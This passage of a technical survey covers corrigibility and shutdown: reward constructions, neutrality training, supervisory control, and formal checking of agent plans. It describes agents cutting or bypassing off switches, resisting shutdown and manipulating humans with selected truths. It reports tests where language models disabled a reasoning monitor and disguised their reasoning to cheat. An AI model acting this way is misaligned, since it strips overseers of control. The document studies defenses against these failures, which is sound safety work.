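The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead gives the AI the goal of satisfying the human's preferences but leaves it uncertain what they are. With the previous section's mix of good and bad plans, the AI averages −5 if it acts without asking and 5 if it lets the human stop the bad plans, so it waits.

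This works only if the AI already has the human's utility as its goal, and people want an off switch mainly in case it doesn't. The AI also has no incentive to wait if it is sure that a plan is good and the human sometimes stops good plans by mistake, because waiting can then only make the outcome worse. Later work on the game found that giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to wait, because the decision to wait conveys information.

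### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the off-switch game but rewards waiting directly. In each round the assistant sends a message and then does one of three things. It can disable the switch and act, turn itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to answer "on" or "off". Its reward is a weighted sum of five scores:

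| Score | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 if it waits, −1 if it acts without asking or turns itself off | α₁ = 10 |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in its estimate of the probability that the switch works | α₂ = 7 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 6 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in several auxiliary scores | α₄ = 5 |
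| U₅, the task | Between −B and B (here B = 1) | α₅ = 1 |

U₄ adapts attainable utility preservation to an assistant that can't see the whole state, by comparing the auxiliary scores it expects before and after acting. One of these scores can be whether the switch works. Nayebi counts the switch as working in a state if the assistant would shut down after waiting there and getting the answer "off". This is a fact about a branch of the tree, whether or not the human ever takes it. U₂ is therefore a modal reward in Skalse and Abate's sense. Unlike an ordinary reward, it distinguishes a working switch that a contented human never uses from a missing switch.

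The weights have to be far enough apart:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|, where |c| is the smallest impact penalty above zero

The example weights meet these conditions if |c| is ½. Nayebi's Theorem 1 then implies that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, doesn't lie, has no impact on the auxiliary scores, and does the task as well as those limits allow.

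The proof replaces each bad choice with a good one. If the assistant sometimes acts without asking, changing each of those choices to waiting gains 2α₁, or 20 points, on deference. The change loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on the other scores, which is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so waiting is better whatever the task. The same kind of replacement works for lies and side effects. A large enough reward could outweigh the penalty for cutting the switch described in an earlier section, but that can't happen here because the task is never worth more than B.

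α₂ is missing from the three conditions, because the score for switch access does no work in the proof. The proof relies on the assumption that waiting never disables the switch, so it doesn't cover a human who approves a plan that happens to cut the wires. U₂ would discourage such a plan, but it has a defect of its own. It counts changes in either direction, so an assistant that finds a broken switch loses points for repairing it. Soares and colleagues' third condition asks for the opposite.

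The assistant can also still manipulate the human. Once it has maximized the higher-priority scores, it chooses whichever true message most improves the task score, given how she will react. It can pick the truths that persuade her, or say nothing. This is harmless if the task score is her own utility, but then she has less need of an off switch.

The theorem also assumes that some true message always leads to no impact. If the approved task changes an auxiliary score, the assistant may do better by sending a true message that makes the human refuse.

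Nayebi proves that corrigibility in this sense and benefit to the human are logically independent, using two small games:

- **Corrigible but harmful.** The plan is worth −2 to the human and shutdown −1. The assistant behaves perfectly, but the human approves every plan and ends up with −2.
- **Beneficial but not corrigible.** The plan is worth a small positive amount and shutdown 0. The assistant always disables the switch and acts without asking, and the human gains.

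The human in the harmful game isn't vigilant, since she should have chosen shutdown. Shutdown isn't safe in that game either. If the human is vigilant and shutdown is safe on average, Carey and Everitt's result applies, and an assistant with the five scores brings an expected benefit of at least 0.

### From one round to many

Theorem 3 extends this to T rounds, with scores that the assistant has learned imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned reward for one round, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible total. The probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or has a side effect is at most

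(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × Σⱼ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1)).

Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the minimum amounts the assistant gains in a single round by waiting, telling the truth and avoiding impact, respectively. With the example weights, they are 1, 5 and ½. The theorem requires each of them to be larger than ε₀, an upper limit on what the assistant could gain in later rounds by misbehaving now. ε₀ equals 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round.

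This requirement is severe because γ must be below 1/9, a stricter limit than the 1/3 Nayebi gives for the most favorable case. Since α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄, the largest reward in a round is more than 4α₄, while Δ₃ is at most α₄. So α₄ has to exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ < 1/9. At that level, a reward two steps away counts for about an eightieth of its value, and no agent that plans ahead discounts so steeply.

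The condition still fails for γ ≥ ½ if the rewards are clipped, as Nayebi suggests for larger γ. When every round's reward is clipped to lie between −r and r, the gain from obeying is at most 2r, while ε₀ is 2rγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2r when γ ≥ ½.

The last factor in the bound is a problem even when γ is small enough. With γ = 0.05, it reaches 168,421 after five rounds, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. Because of the discounting, a lie in round five barely lowers the total, so an assistant that is very slightly worse than optimal can tell one.

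Theorem 3 also guarantees a net benefit to the human if the expected task score never falls below B. But B is also the maximum task score, and when the required minimum equals the maximum, the permitted error is zero. Another bound applies to a measure of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1, but over 100 rounds it still allows a 99.9 percent chance that the measure exceeds one half.

Nayebi motivates the five scores with a proof that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent could rewire that reward to something higher. The weighted sum of the scores is still one number per round, but it avoids this result partly because Theorem 3 assumes a fixed maximum reward in every later round, which rules out such rewiring.

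Nayebi stipulates that any agent the assistant creates inherits the five scores. An attacker could overwrite these scores, and Nayebi proves that no program can check every altered agent.

The one-round theorem is a good argument for putting deference above a capped task score, but the extension to many rounds is too weak to rely on. This construction is the only one in this section whose objective directly rewards keeping the human able to force shutdown.

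### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes almost any existing goal and turns it into a corrigible one. People can send the agent *updates* to its goal through designated channels, and shutdown counts as an update. The transformation has three parts:

1. Every action includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives while the agent acts. Refusing costs nothing.
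2. A predictor estimates the total that each action would earn under the original goal if the agent refused updates and kept pursuing that goal.
3. The agent gets this estimate as an immediate reward, plus a bonus δ if it accepts updates. It is *myopic*, meaning that it gives later rewards no weight.

As a formula, with Q for the predicted total,

R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts.

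Suppose the AI can finish a job worth 10 points in two steps, but there is a 90 percent chance that someone asks it to shut down on the way. It can first take a detour that disables the switch, which adds two steps. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the plans score as follows:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 0.8 | 9.1 |
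| Disable the switch first, refuse | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Disable the switch first, accept | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Under the original goal, the AI refuses shutdown, or disables the switch if the designer removes the option to refuse. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to its destination and accepts shutdown. The AI can refuse without losing any reward, so it has no reason to avoid shutdown in ways that would lose reward. It then receives the reward for refusing even though it accepts. Because it is myopic, it has no incentive to prevent its goal from changing later.

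Hudson's main theorem requires that the original goal concern only the environment, not which goal the agent has, and that the same action have the same results whatever the agent's goal is. Under these conditions, the transformed goal is corrigible, and until someone asks for an update, it leads to results as good as the original goal's, judged by the original goal. Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct, which would violate the second condition but in the transformed goal's favor.

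The agent also has no incentive to avoid being stopped in the middle of an action. Because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, it gains nothing by choosing an action that alters its goal or its predictor.

In these theorems, a goal is corrigible if making it immune to updates would never change which actions are best. This condition concerns incentives and doesn't require obedience, which comes from the bonus. If the designer gave the bonus for refusing requests instead of accepting them, the best actions still wouldn't depend on whether updates take effect, so the goal would meet the definition even though the agent refused every request.

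The definition doesn't protect the switch either. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an action that prevents updates without losing any reward, and recommends designing the update channels so that disrupting them loses at least a little. An action that also saves effort is a bigger problem, because the AI would prefer it. If a shortcut through the switch's wiring would finish the job in one step, the shortcut's predicted total would be 9 instead of 8.1, and the AI would take it.

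So the guarantee concerns rewards and removes only the AI's motive to resist. It conflicts with the human's ability to force shutdown, because as long as the AI has a working option to refuse, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is false wherever the AI could use that option, although AG EF off can still hold. A designer could remove the option after training, but the predictions would have to stay the same as for an agent that could refuse. If the predictor learned that refusal no longer works, the estimate for going straight there would fall from 8.1 to 0.8, and disabling the switch would become the best plan again.

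To keep successors corrigible, Hudson adds a large penalty for any action that creates a non-corrigible agent. The designer must already know which actions those are, and Hudson leaves a general definition to later work.

### Hudson's tests

In one test, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal and had to pass a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90 percent of the time. The agent could refuse the request or push a button beforehand to disable the tile. The table gives the percentage of 64 trained agents that took each action when this was the only active shutdown tile.

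| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the tile | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.8 | 0 | 89.1 |
| Large reward for accepting shutdown | 9.4 | 0 | 89.1 |
| Unable to refuse | 1.6 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| Transformed goal | 92.2 | 0 | 7.8 |

Hard-coding agents to obey shutdown requests led most of them to disable the tile, so an agent that has to obey a switch may still have a strong reason to disable it. The agents offered a large reward for accepting shutdown mostly refused, even though accepting earned 128 points and reaching the goal earned only 32. All the agents had first practiced on routes where they refused every request, and this group evidently didn't unlearn the habit. The transformed goal may therefore have done better partly because it was easier to learn.

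In another test, agents picked fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95 to 98 percent of runs, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5 percent for agents with standard training. Agents that couldn't refuse updates avoided supervision instead. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.3 pieces per run under supervision, compared with 7.8 for standard agents, and their total harvest of ripe fruit was a third smaller. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but when it was scarce, agents given this reward accepted an update in 74 percent of runs.

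Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by changing only the prompt. The models received 64 programming tasks that can't be solved without cheating, along with instructions to cheat. Hudson also told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected cheating. The models could turn the monitor off with a simple command.

| Model | Disabled the monitor, ordinary goal | Disabled the monitor, transformed goal |
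|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% |

Attempts to disguise the reasoning fell too, on average from 17 percent to 0.1 percent, while the models cheated about as often as before. But the transformed goal was an instruction for the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the test mostly measures whether they follow that instruction. Hudson suggests training models on the transformed goal, which would be a better test of the theory.

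### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's theorem that indifference to shutdown is rare assumes that the agent has complete preferences. This means that, given any two courses of events, the agent either prefers one or is so exactly indifferent that the slightest improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. Thornley (2025) drops this assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* and proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a complete course of events up to the agent's shutdown.

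If the fact-discovering agent from the previous section satisfied POST, it would have no preference between any short course and any long one. Adding one fact to the long course, or even a thousand, wouldn't change this. Between two courses of the same length, it would still prefer the one with more facts.

"No preference" here describes behavior, and means that the agent chooses at random. It would be alarming if the agent also chose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that real choices are between *lotteries*, or probability distributions over trajectories. A competent agent never completely rules out any trajectory length, so resisting and complying both give some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. They differ only in how they divide the probability between the two.

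Thornley argues that a POST agent won't pay to change this division. Someone who doesn't care which flavor of free ice cream a spinning wheel picks won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. An agent that never pays to shift probability between lengths satisfies *Neutrality*. For example, a misaligned agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it:

| | Probability of late shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late |
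|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |

Resisting shutdown gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it gives 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips whether it comes early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2), so the agent allows it. The main attraction of the proposal is that it works even though nobody managed to give the agent good goals.

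The argument requires resistance to cost the agent something at some length and gain it nothing at any other. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because the agent could have spent the effort on its goals, but discusses two exceptions:

- **Accidental resistance.** The agent builds its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.
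- **Evidence of power.** The agent takes surviving its own resistance as a sign that it is powerful and could make 10 paperclips afterwards instead of 2. Comparing lengths then gives no verdict. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any effort would be an even better sign, so such an agent would resist only feebly.

As the factory example shows, the guarantee concerns preferences between complete paths, grouped by length. It removes a motive for cutting the switch but doesn't protect the switch. In the switch example with a contented human, the agent runs forever whether it continues or cuts the switch. Both paths have the same length, so the agent prefers the one on which it gets more work done. It therefore cuts the switch if doing so saves effort, and leaves it alone if cutting takes effort.

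Copies are less of a problem because an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. Thornley expects that making a capable agent that isn't neutral would require a new training process, which people could watch for.

### A shutdown order that might fail

Neutrality often gives no verdict on ordinary work. Suppose an agent manages someone's money. "Exploit" earns a dollar now, and "invest" earns three dollars in the next step if the agent is still running. Exploiting is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. For each length that has any chance of occurring, the agent works out its expected utility given that length. It then adds these numbers up without weighting them by probability:

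| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent invests, which is sensible in Thornley's example, where early shutdown has a probability of only 1 percent. Now suppose the owner has ordered a shutdown, and the order has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The sums stay the same, so the agent still invests, giving up a nearly certain dollar to prepare for the unlikely case that the shutdown fails.

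Hudson objects that Thornley's agents treat a very small probability of persisting through a shutdown command as if it were a certainty. This can reduce their performance, and Hudson argues that it also makes them less than fully corrigible. The agent doesn't resist the command, but it spends the time before it shuts down on plans that people have just told it to drop.

Thornley's framework offers a partial remedy, since training can set the weight of each length in the sum. If late shutdown counted for a millionth as much, the agent would take the dollar, but it would also refuse to invest on an ordinary day, when it is almost sure to keep running. The weights must stay fixed even though the real probabilities change with every order, because an agent that weighted lengths by their real probabilities would again gain by changing those probabilities.

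### Training agents to be neutral

An ordinary reward can't require random choice, because every MDP has an optimal policy that involves no chance. Thornley and colleagues solve this by having the agent play the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. Each round, it can collect coins and may press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c in round i is

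λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, a coin in the third round has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if the agent chose the same length in both earlier rounds, and by 1.11 if it chose the other length both times. Variety pays, but an agent without memory can achieve it only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policies choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at each.

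They measure neutrality in bits, with a maximum of 1 when there are two lengths, and usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects at its chosen length. In their main grid, agents trained this way scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94. The designer doesn't need to know m exactly. In a grid where one length offered up to ten times as much as the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5.

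These agents used a lookup table and trained on each grid separately. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also trained language models on written descriptions of similar choices.

| Agent | Neutrality on new tasks | Usefulness on new tasks |
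|---|---|---|
| Network, PPO | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Network, A2C | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Language model | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The networks were 11 and 18 percent more useful than networks with an ordinary reward, possibly because choosing at random kept them from memorizing the training grids.

High scores here mean that an agent presses the delay button about half the time when it gives up nothing by pressing. The safety argument also depends on the claim that such an agent will satisfy Neutrality, meaning that it won't give anything up to influence when it is shut down. Cullen and colleagues tested this by offering language models that trade-off in choices unlike those in training. The training reduced the average probability that the models gave something up to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which this was the most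 likely choice fell from more than half to at most 1 percent. This is real progress, but Neutrality requires a probability of 0.

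## Checking and enforcing the property in a working system

Training can make an AI less inclined to resist shutdown, but the AI is still able to resist. Control engineers instead disable the harmful moves. A standard method from the 1980s disables as few moves as possible while keeping a chosen kind of state reachable. If that state is "off", the method enforces AG EF off.

### Supervisory control

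The method belongs to supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded. It starts with a *plant*, a transition system that contains everything a machine could do if nothing held it back. A *supervisor* observes the plant and disables some of its moves. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, give four requirements for a supervisor:

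- Safety: the controlled system always obeys the rules the engineer has written.
- Controllability: the supervisor never disables an uncontrollable move, such as a person pressing a button.
- Nonblocking: from every reachable state, some path leads to a *marked* state.
- Maximal permissiveness: the supervisor restricts the plant no more than the other three requirements demand.

If the engineer marks only the "off" states, nonblocking is exactly AG EF off. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) contrasts nonblocking with liveness, which requires that the system actually return to a marked state infinitely often. The contented human's AI is nonblocking because it can always reach an off state, but it is not live because it doesn't return to one infinitely often.

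A computer can construct the supervisor as follows:

1. Mark as bad every state that breaks a safety rule.
2. Search backwards from the marked states through states that aren't bad. Any state the search doesn't find becomes bad.
3. Any state with an uncontrollable move into a bad state becomes bad too, since the supervisor couldn't prevent that move.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
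5. If the starting state is bad, no supervisor exists. Otherwise, disable every controllable move from a remaining state into a bad one.

Step 2 is the backward search used earlier to check AG EF off. It has to be repeated because removing one state can cut another state's only route to a marked state.

In the switch example with both "bypass" and "cut", assume that the supervisor can disable the AI's moves but not the human's. C is bad because, as shown by the earlier search, it is the only state with no path to S. The only move into C from another state is "cut", which is controllable, so no other state becomes bad. The supervisor disables "cut" and allows everything else, including "bypass".

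Small changes to the example give different results:

| Change | Bad states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | Disable "cut" |
| Bypassing exposes the switch's wires, which may burn out at B and lead to C | C, B | Disable "cut" and "bypass" |
| The AI can cut the switch without the supervisor being able to prevent it | C, W, H, B | No supervisor exists |

In the second row, the supervisor has to act one move early because it can't stop the wires from burning out. In the third row, W is bad because of "cut", H is bad because the human may wait and return the AI to W, and B is bad because its only exit leads to W.

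Engineers often build a separate supervisor for each rule, and Goorden and colleagues warn that such supervisors can conflict. If the AI can reach the human by two routes, one supervisor might close the first route and another the second. Shutdown would remain reachable under either supervisor alone, but not under both.

### Making sure the human can force shutdown

With only "cut" disabled, the AI can still go to B and stay there, so the supervisor has to disable more to satisfy the stronger formula AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off. One way is to count the fewest steps from each remaining state to S, which gives 1 for H, 2 for W and 3 for B, and then allow the AI only moves that lower the count. At W, "continue" lowers it to 1 and "bypass" raises it to 3, so the supervisor disables "bypass" too. The human keeps all her moves and can force shutdown by pressing the switch when she gets to it.

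Disabling "stay" instead wouldn't be enough, because the AI could alternate between "bypass" and "repair" forever. But a supervisor with a memory could allow one bypass if the AI then repairs the switch and continues to H. Another could allow two bypasses in a row, or a thousand. Each of these is more permissive than the last, but a supervisor that sets no limit on bypasses fails, so this requirement has no most permissive supervisor. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020) note in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* that a unique most permissive solution exists for processes that terminate, but not in general for those that run forever.

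A deadline solves this problem. If the human must always be able to force shutdown within two steps, the supervisor can't allow any bypasses. With a four-step deadline, the supervisor can allow one bypass between her turns, provided a repair follows immediately.

All this assumes that the AI always moves when it can. A real machine might do nothing at B, even if "repair" is its only permitted move. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) covers supervisors that can also force certain events, and extends the algorithm to record the states where they do so.

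### Obliging games

A controller can satisfy a conditional requirement by preventing the condition from ever arising. Majumdar and Schmuck point out that under a specification of the form "if the plant behaves as assumed, the result is good", a controller can "cheat" by stopping the plant from behaving as assumed. "Off whenever pressed" has the same weakness, since an AI can satisfy it by cutting its switch so that no press can occur. Supervisory control rules this out by requiring that the plant always remain able to fulfil the assumption. Majumdar and Schmuck note that this requirement isn't a linear property, which agrees with the earlier proof about AG EF off.

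They show that finding such a controller amounts to solving an *obliging game*, a type of game introduced by Chatterjee, Horn and Löding (2010), in *Obliging games*. Two players, Eve (the controller) and Adam (the environment), move through a graph forever. Eve needs a strategy that meets two conditions:

- Every path that her strategy allows satisfies her own objective.
- After any finite history that her strategy allows, Adam can still continue in a way that satisfies his objective.

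Suppose Eve is the AI and Adam is the human. Eve's objective is "off whenever pressed" and Adam's is "the switch gets pressed". The policy "always continue" meets both conditions. Cutting the switch, or bypassing it and staying in B, meets only the first. A designer could give Eve further objectives, such as finishing her work, and have a computer search for a policy that achieves them without taking away Adam's option.

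The guarantee covers only the policy the computer finds, whereas AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off covers every policy.

In *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, Hausmann and Piterman (2024) solve these games by having Eve name a *witness*, a complete continuation that satisfies Adam's objective. Adam can follow it forever or leave it, and if he leaves, Eve has to name another. In the switch example, "continue, press, off" is a witness at W. This suggests a practical test that requires the AI to give its operators a route to shutdown whenever they ask, and has them sometimes try the route. Hausmann and Piterman also prove that one of the two players always has a winning strategy if Adam may use a more general kind of strategy than usual.

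### Viability kernels

A related idea from control theory is the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which an agent can avoid a given set of failure states forever. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop may be outside the kernel before it hits anything. If a designer counts every state from which shutdown is unreachable as a failure, keeping shutdown reachable means staying inside the kernel. In the switch example, the only failure state is C, and the kernel contains W, H, S and B.

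*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that earn a bonus for *entropy*, which here means choosing actions unpredictably. A safe agent can vary its choice only among actions that keep it in the kernel, so the bonus favors states with many such actions. On a grid with a cliff, agents with a larger bonus stayed further from the edge. They took longer to reach their target but were safer when random errors disturbed their movement.

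The bonus preserves the agent's options, though, which can work against the human. Suppose the AI is not allowed to cut its switch, the human always waits, and the AI earns only the bonus, with γ = 0.9. The AI has two safe moves at W and two at B, but no choice at H, where the human decides. The policy with the highest total bonus therefore bypasses the switch at W about two-thirds of the time.

### Checking an agent's plan before it acts

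Language-model agents can take actions that nobody has listed in advance, but some write a plan before acting. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such plans with CTL. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan as a short program, and a second model without access to any tools reads the untrusted text.

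CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite transition system before the agent uses any tools. It labels the states with the tool calls made there and whether the data come from a trusted source. A standard model checker then tests the system against a list of CTL formulas. If a formula fails, the planning model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the plan.

Some formulas come from the user's request. For these, the language model chooses from ten templates, and ordinary code turns its choice into CTL. One template is AG (a → EF b), meaning that after the agent does a, it must still be possible to do b. For example, when a user asks an agent to check recent bank transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious, the plan must keep the password change possible after the check. With "the agent starts work" as a and "the agent stops" as b, the same template would give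 a shutdown requirement.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| CaMeL's security policies that CaMeLoT could check in advance | 22 of 28 |
| Plans on which the two systems agreed | 59 of 75 |
| Unsafe plans caught in a computer security scenario | 7 of 7 |
| Violations of rules taken from requests or policies | 20 of 20 |

A simplified version of CaMeL caught only one of the seven unsafe plans. The perfect scores are for plans that the researchers wrote to break one particular rule. The scores show that the checker works on such rules, but not how many dangers it would miss in practice.

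Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear temporal logic would have been enough for their examples. It can express most of their formulas, but not AG (a → EF b), for the same reason that it cannot express AG EF off.

CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions in loops and "if" statements and lets the model take either branch. The model may therefore contain paths that the real plan could never follow. If the rule is that something must never happen, these extra paths can at worst cause a safe plan to be rejected. But they can also cause a plan to wrongly pass a check that "b remains possible". For example, if the plan changes the password only under a condition that can never be true, the model still contains a path to the change, so the plan passes.

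### Trees built from sampled runs

A safe plan can still go wrong when a machine carries it out. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a language model controlling a household robot translates safety rules correctly into temporal logic, whether its plans obey the rules, and whether its actions obey them in a simulator. For the last check, it runs each task five times, merges the runs into a tree and checks the tree with CTL. The table shows how often three models, all since superseded, achieved the goal without breaking a safety rule.

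| Model | Plans | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88.8% | 15.0% |

The plans and runs come from different simulators and tasks, so execution may not explain the whole drop. But some failures clearly happened during execution. In one run, the plan looked safe, but the robot opened an overhead cabinet while holding a wine bottle and caused a collision.

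Using the counterexamples as feedback also raised one agent's rate of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points for feedback from a language model judge. The judge missed nearly 83 percent of the unsafe runs.

The tree mainly saves time here. Runs that begin alike share a branch, so checking 100 of them took 0.82 seconds, compared with 18 seconds when the checker went through them one by one. SENTINEL's formulas use only the "all paths" operator A, so none of them requires an option to exist.

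Adding the operator E wouldn't be enough to verify AG EF off, because a sampled tree contains only the branches that somebody has tried:

| Property | Can a sample prove it? | Can a sample disprove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is possible from this state (EF off) | Yes, with one run that ends in shutdown | No |
| The AI never enters C | No | Yes, with one run that enters C |
| Shutdown always remains possible (AG EF off) | No | No |

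Sampled runs alone can neither prove nor disprove AG EF off, the property that shutdown is possible from every reachable state. If the human presses the switch in one run and the AI turns off, that shows shutdown was possible from every state along that run. If nobody presses it in a thousand runs, none of them includes a shutdown, but pressing it might have worked every time. To prove the property, a tester would have to check every reachable state, and to disprove it, every path from at least one of them.

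Testers can learn more by trying one fixed procedure from many saved points in the simulation. From each point, they press the switch at the next opportunity and check whether the AI shuts down within the deadline. Each success proves that shutdown was possible from that point in the simulation, and any failure proves that the procedure doesn't always work. If it works from 3,000 points chosen independently at random, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails from less than 0.1 percent of such points. Zhan and colleagues caution that such statistics assume independent samples from a fixed process, while a language model's behavior varies with its prompt, settings and version.

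### Large systems and wrong models

Zhan and colleagues use sampling because a complete check is often infeasible. A realistic home has far too many states to check, nobody has a compact description of everything a robot's camera might show, and the probabilities of a language model's outputs are not available in a usable form.

Supervisory control has similar difficulties even with ordinary machinery. Goorden and colleagues found that the wrong algorithm runs out of memory on large models of real infrastructure. They avoid much of the work by looking at how the components depend on one another. Suppose each rule lets a component act only when others are in certain states, as when a tunnel barrier may close only if the traffic light is red. If these dependencies never form a loop, and the models meet a few other simple conditions, the rules already form a nonblocking and maximally permissive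 supervisor. Engineers then need to compute a supervisor only for the parts that contain loops. This is a reason to make an off switch depend on as few other components as possible.

A check also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the modeler overlooks a second way to cut the switch, the supervisor won't disable that move. A designer who is unsure whether the AI has some move can safely include it when checking AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off, because extra moves for the AI only make that formula harder to satisfy. With AG EF off, including a move that doesn't exist can hide a problem. If the model gives the AI a "repair" move from C that it doesn't have, the check passes even though the switch is permanently cut.

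### What no general checker can decide

As the previous section mentioned, Nayebi proves that no program can check every agent that an attacker might have altered. The question is whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose such a checker exists.
2. Take any computer program P, and build an agent that does nothing while it runs P and disables its off switch if P ever halts.
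3. This agent violates corrigibility exactly if P halts.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

Nayebi then limits the question to a finite number of steps, H, and states that a randomized program can quickly decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is zero. This is right if neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, because the checker can run them for H steps and see whether a violation occurs. If chance is involved, the claim seems too strong. For example, an agent might guess values for a hundred yes-or-no variables and disable its switch only if they solve a given logic puzzle. The probability of a violation is then above zero exactly if the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast method for deciding this for all such puzzles. Sampling can quickly show only that a violation is unlikely, such as less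 than one in a thousand.

A finite horizon also leaves out whatever happens later. An agent that waits for H steps before it cuts its switch passes the test.

The impossibility proof is about predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Checking AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off in a finite transition system doesn't require such a prediction, because the formula covers every policy, including any an attacker installs. But if the attacker also gives the AI the supervisor's password, the moves the supervisor had disabled become available again, and the designer has to repeat the check with those moves included.
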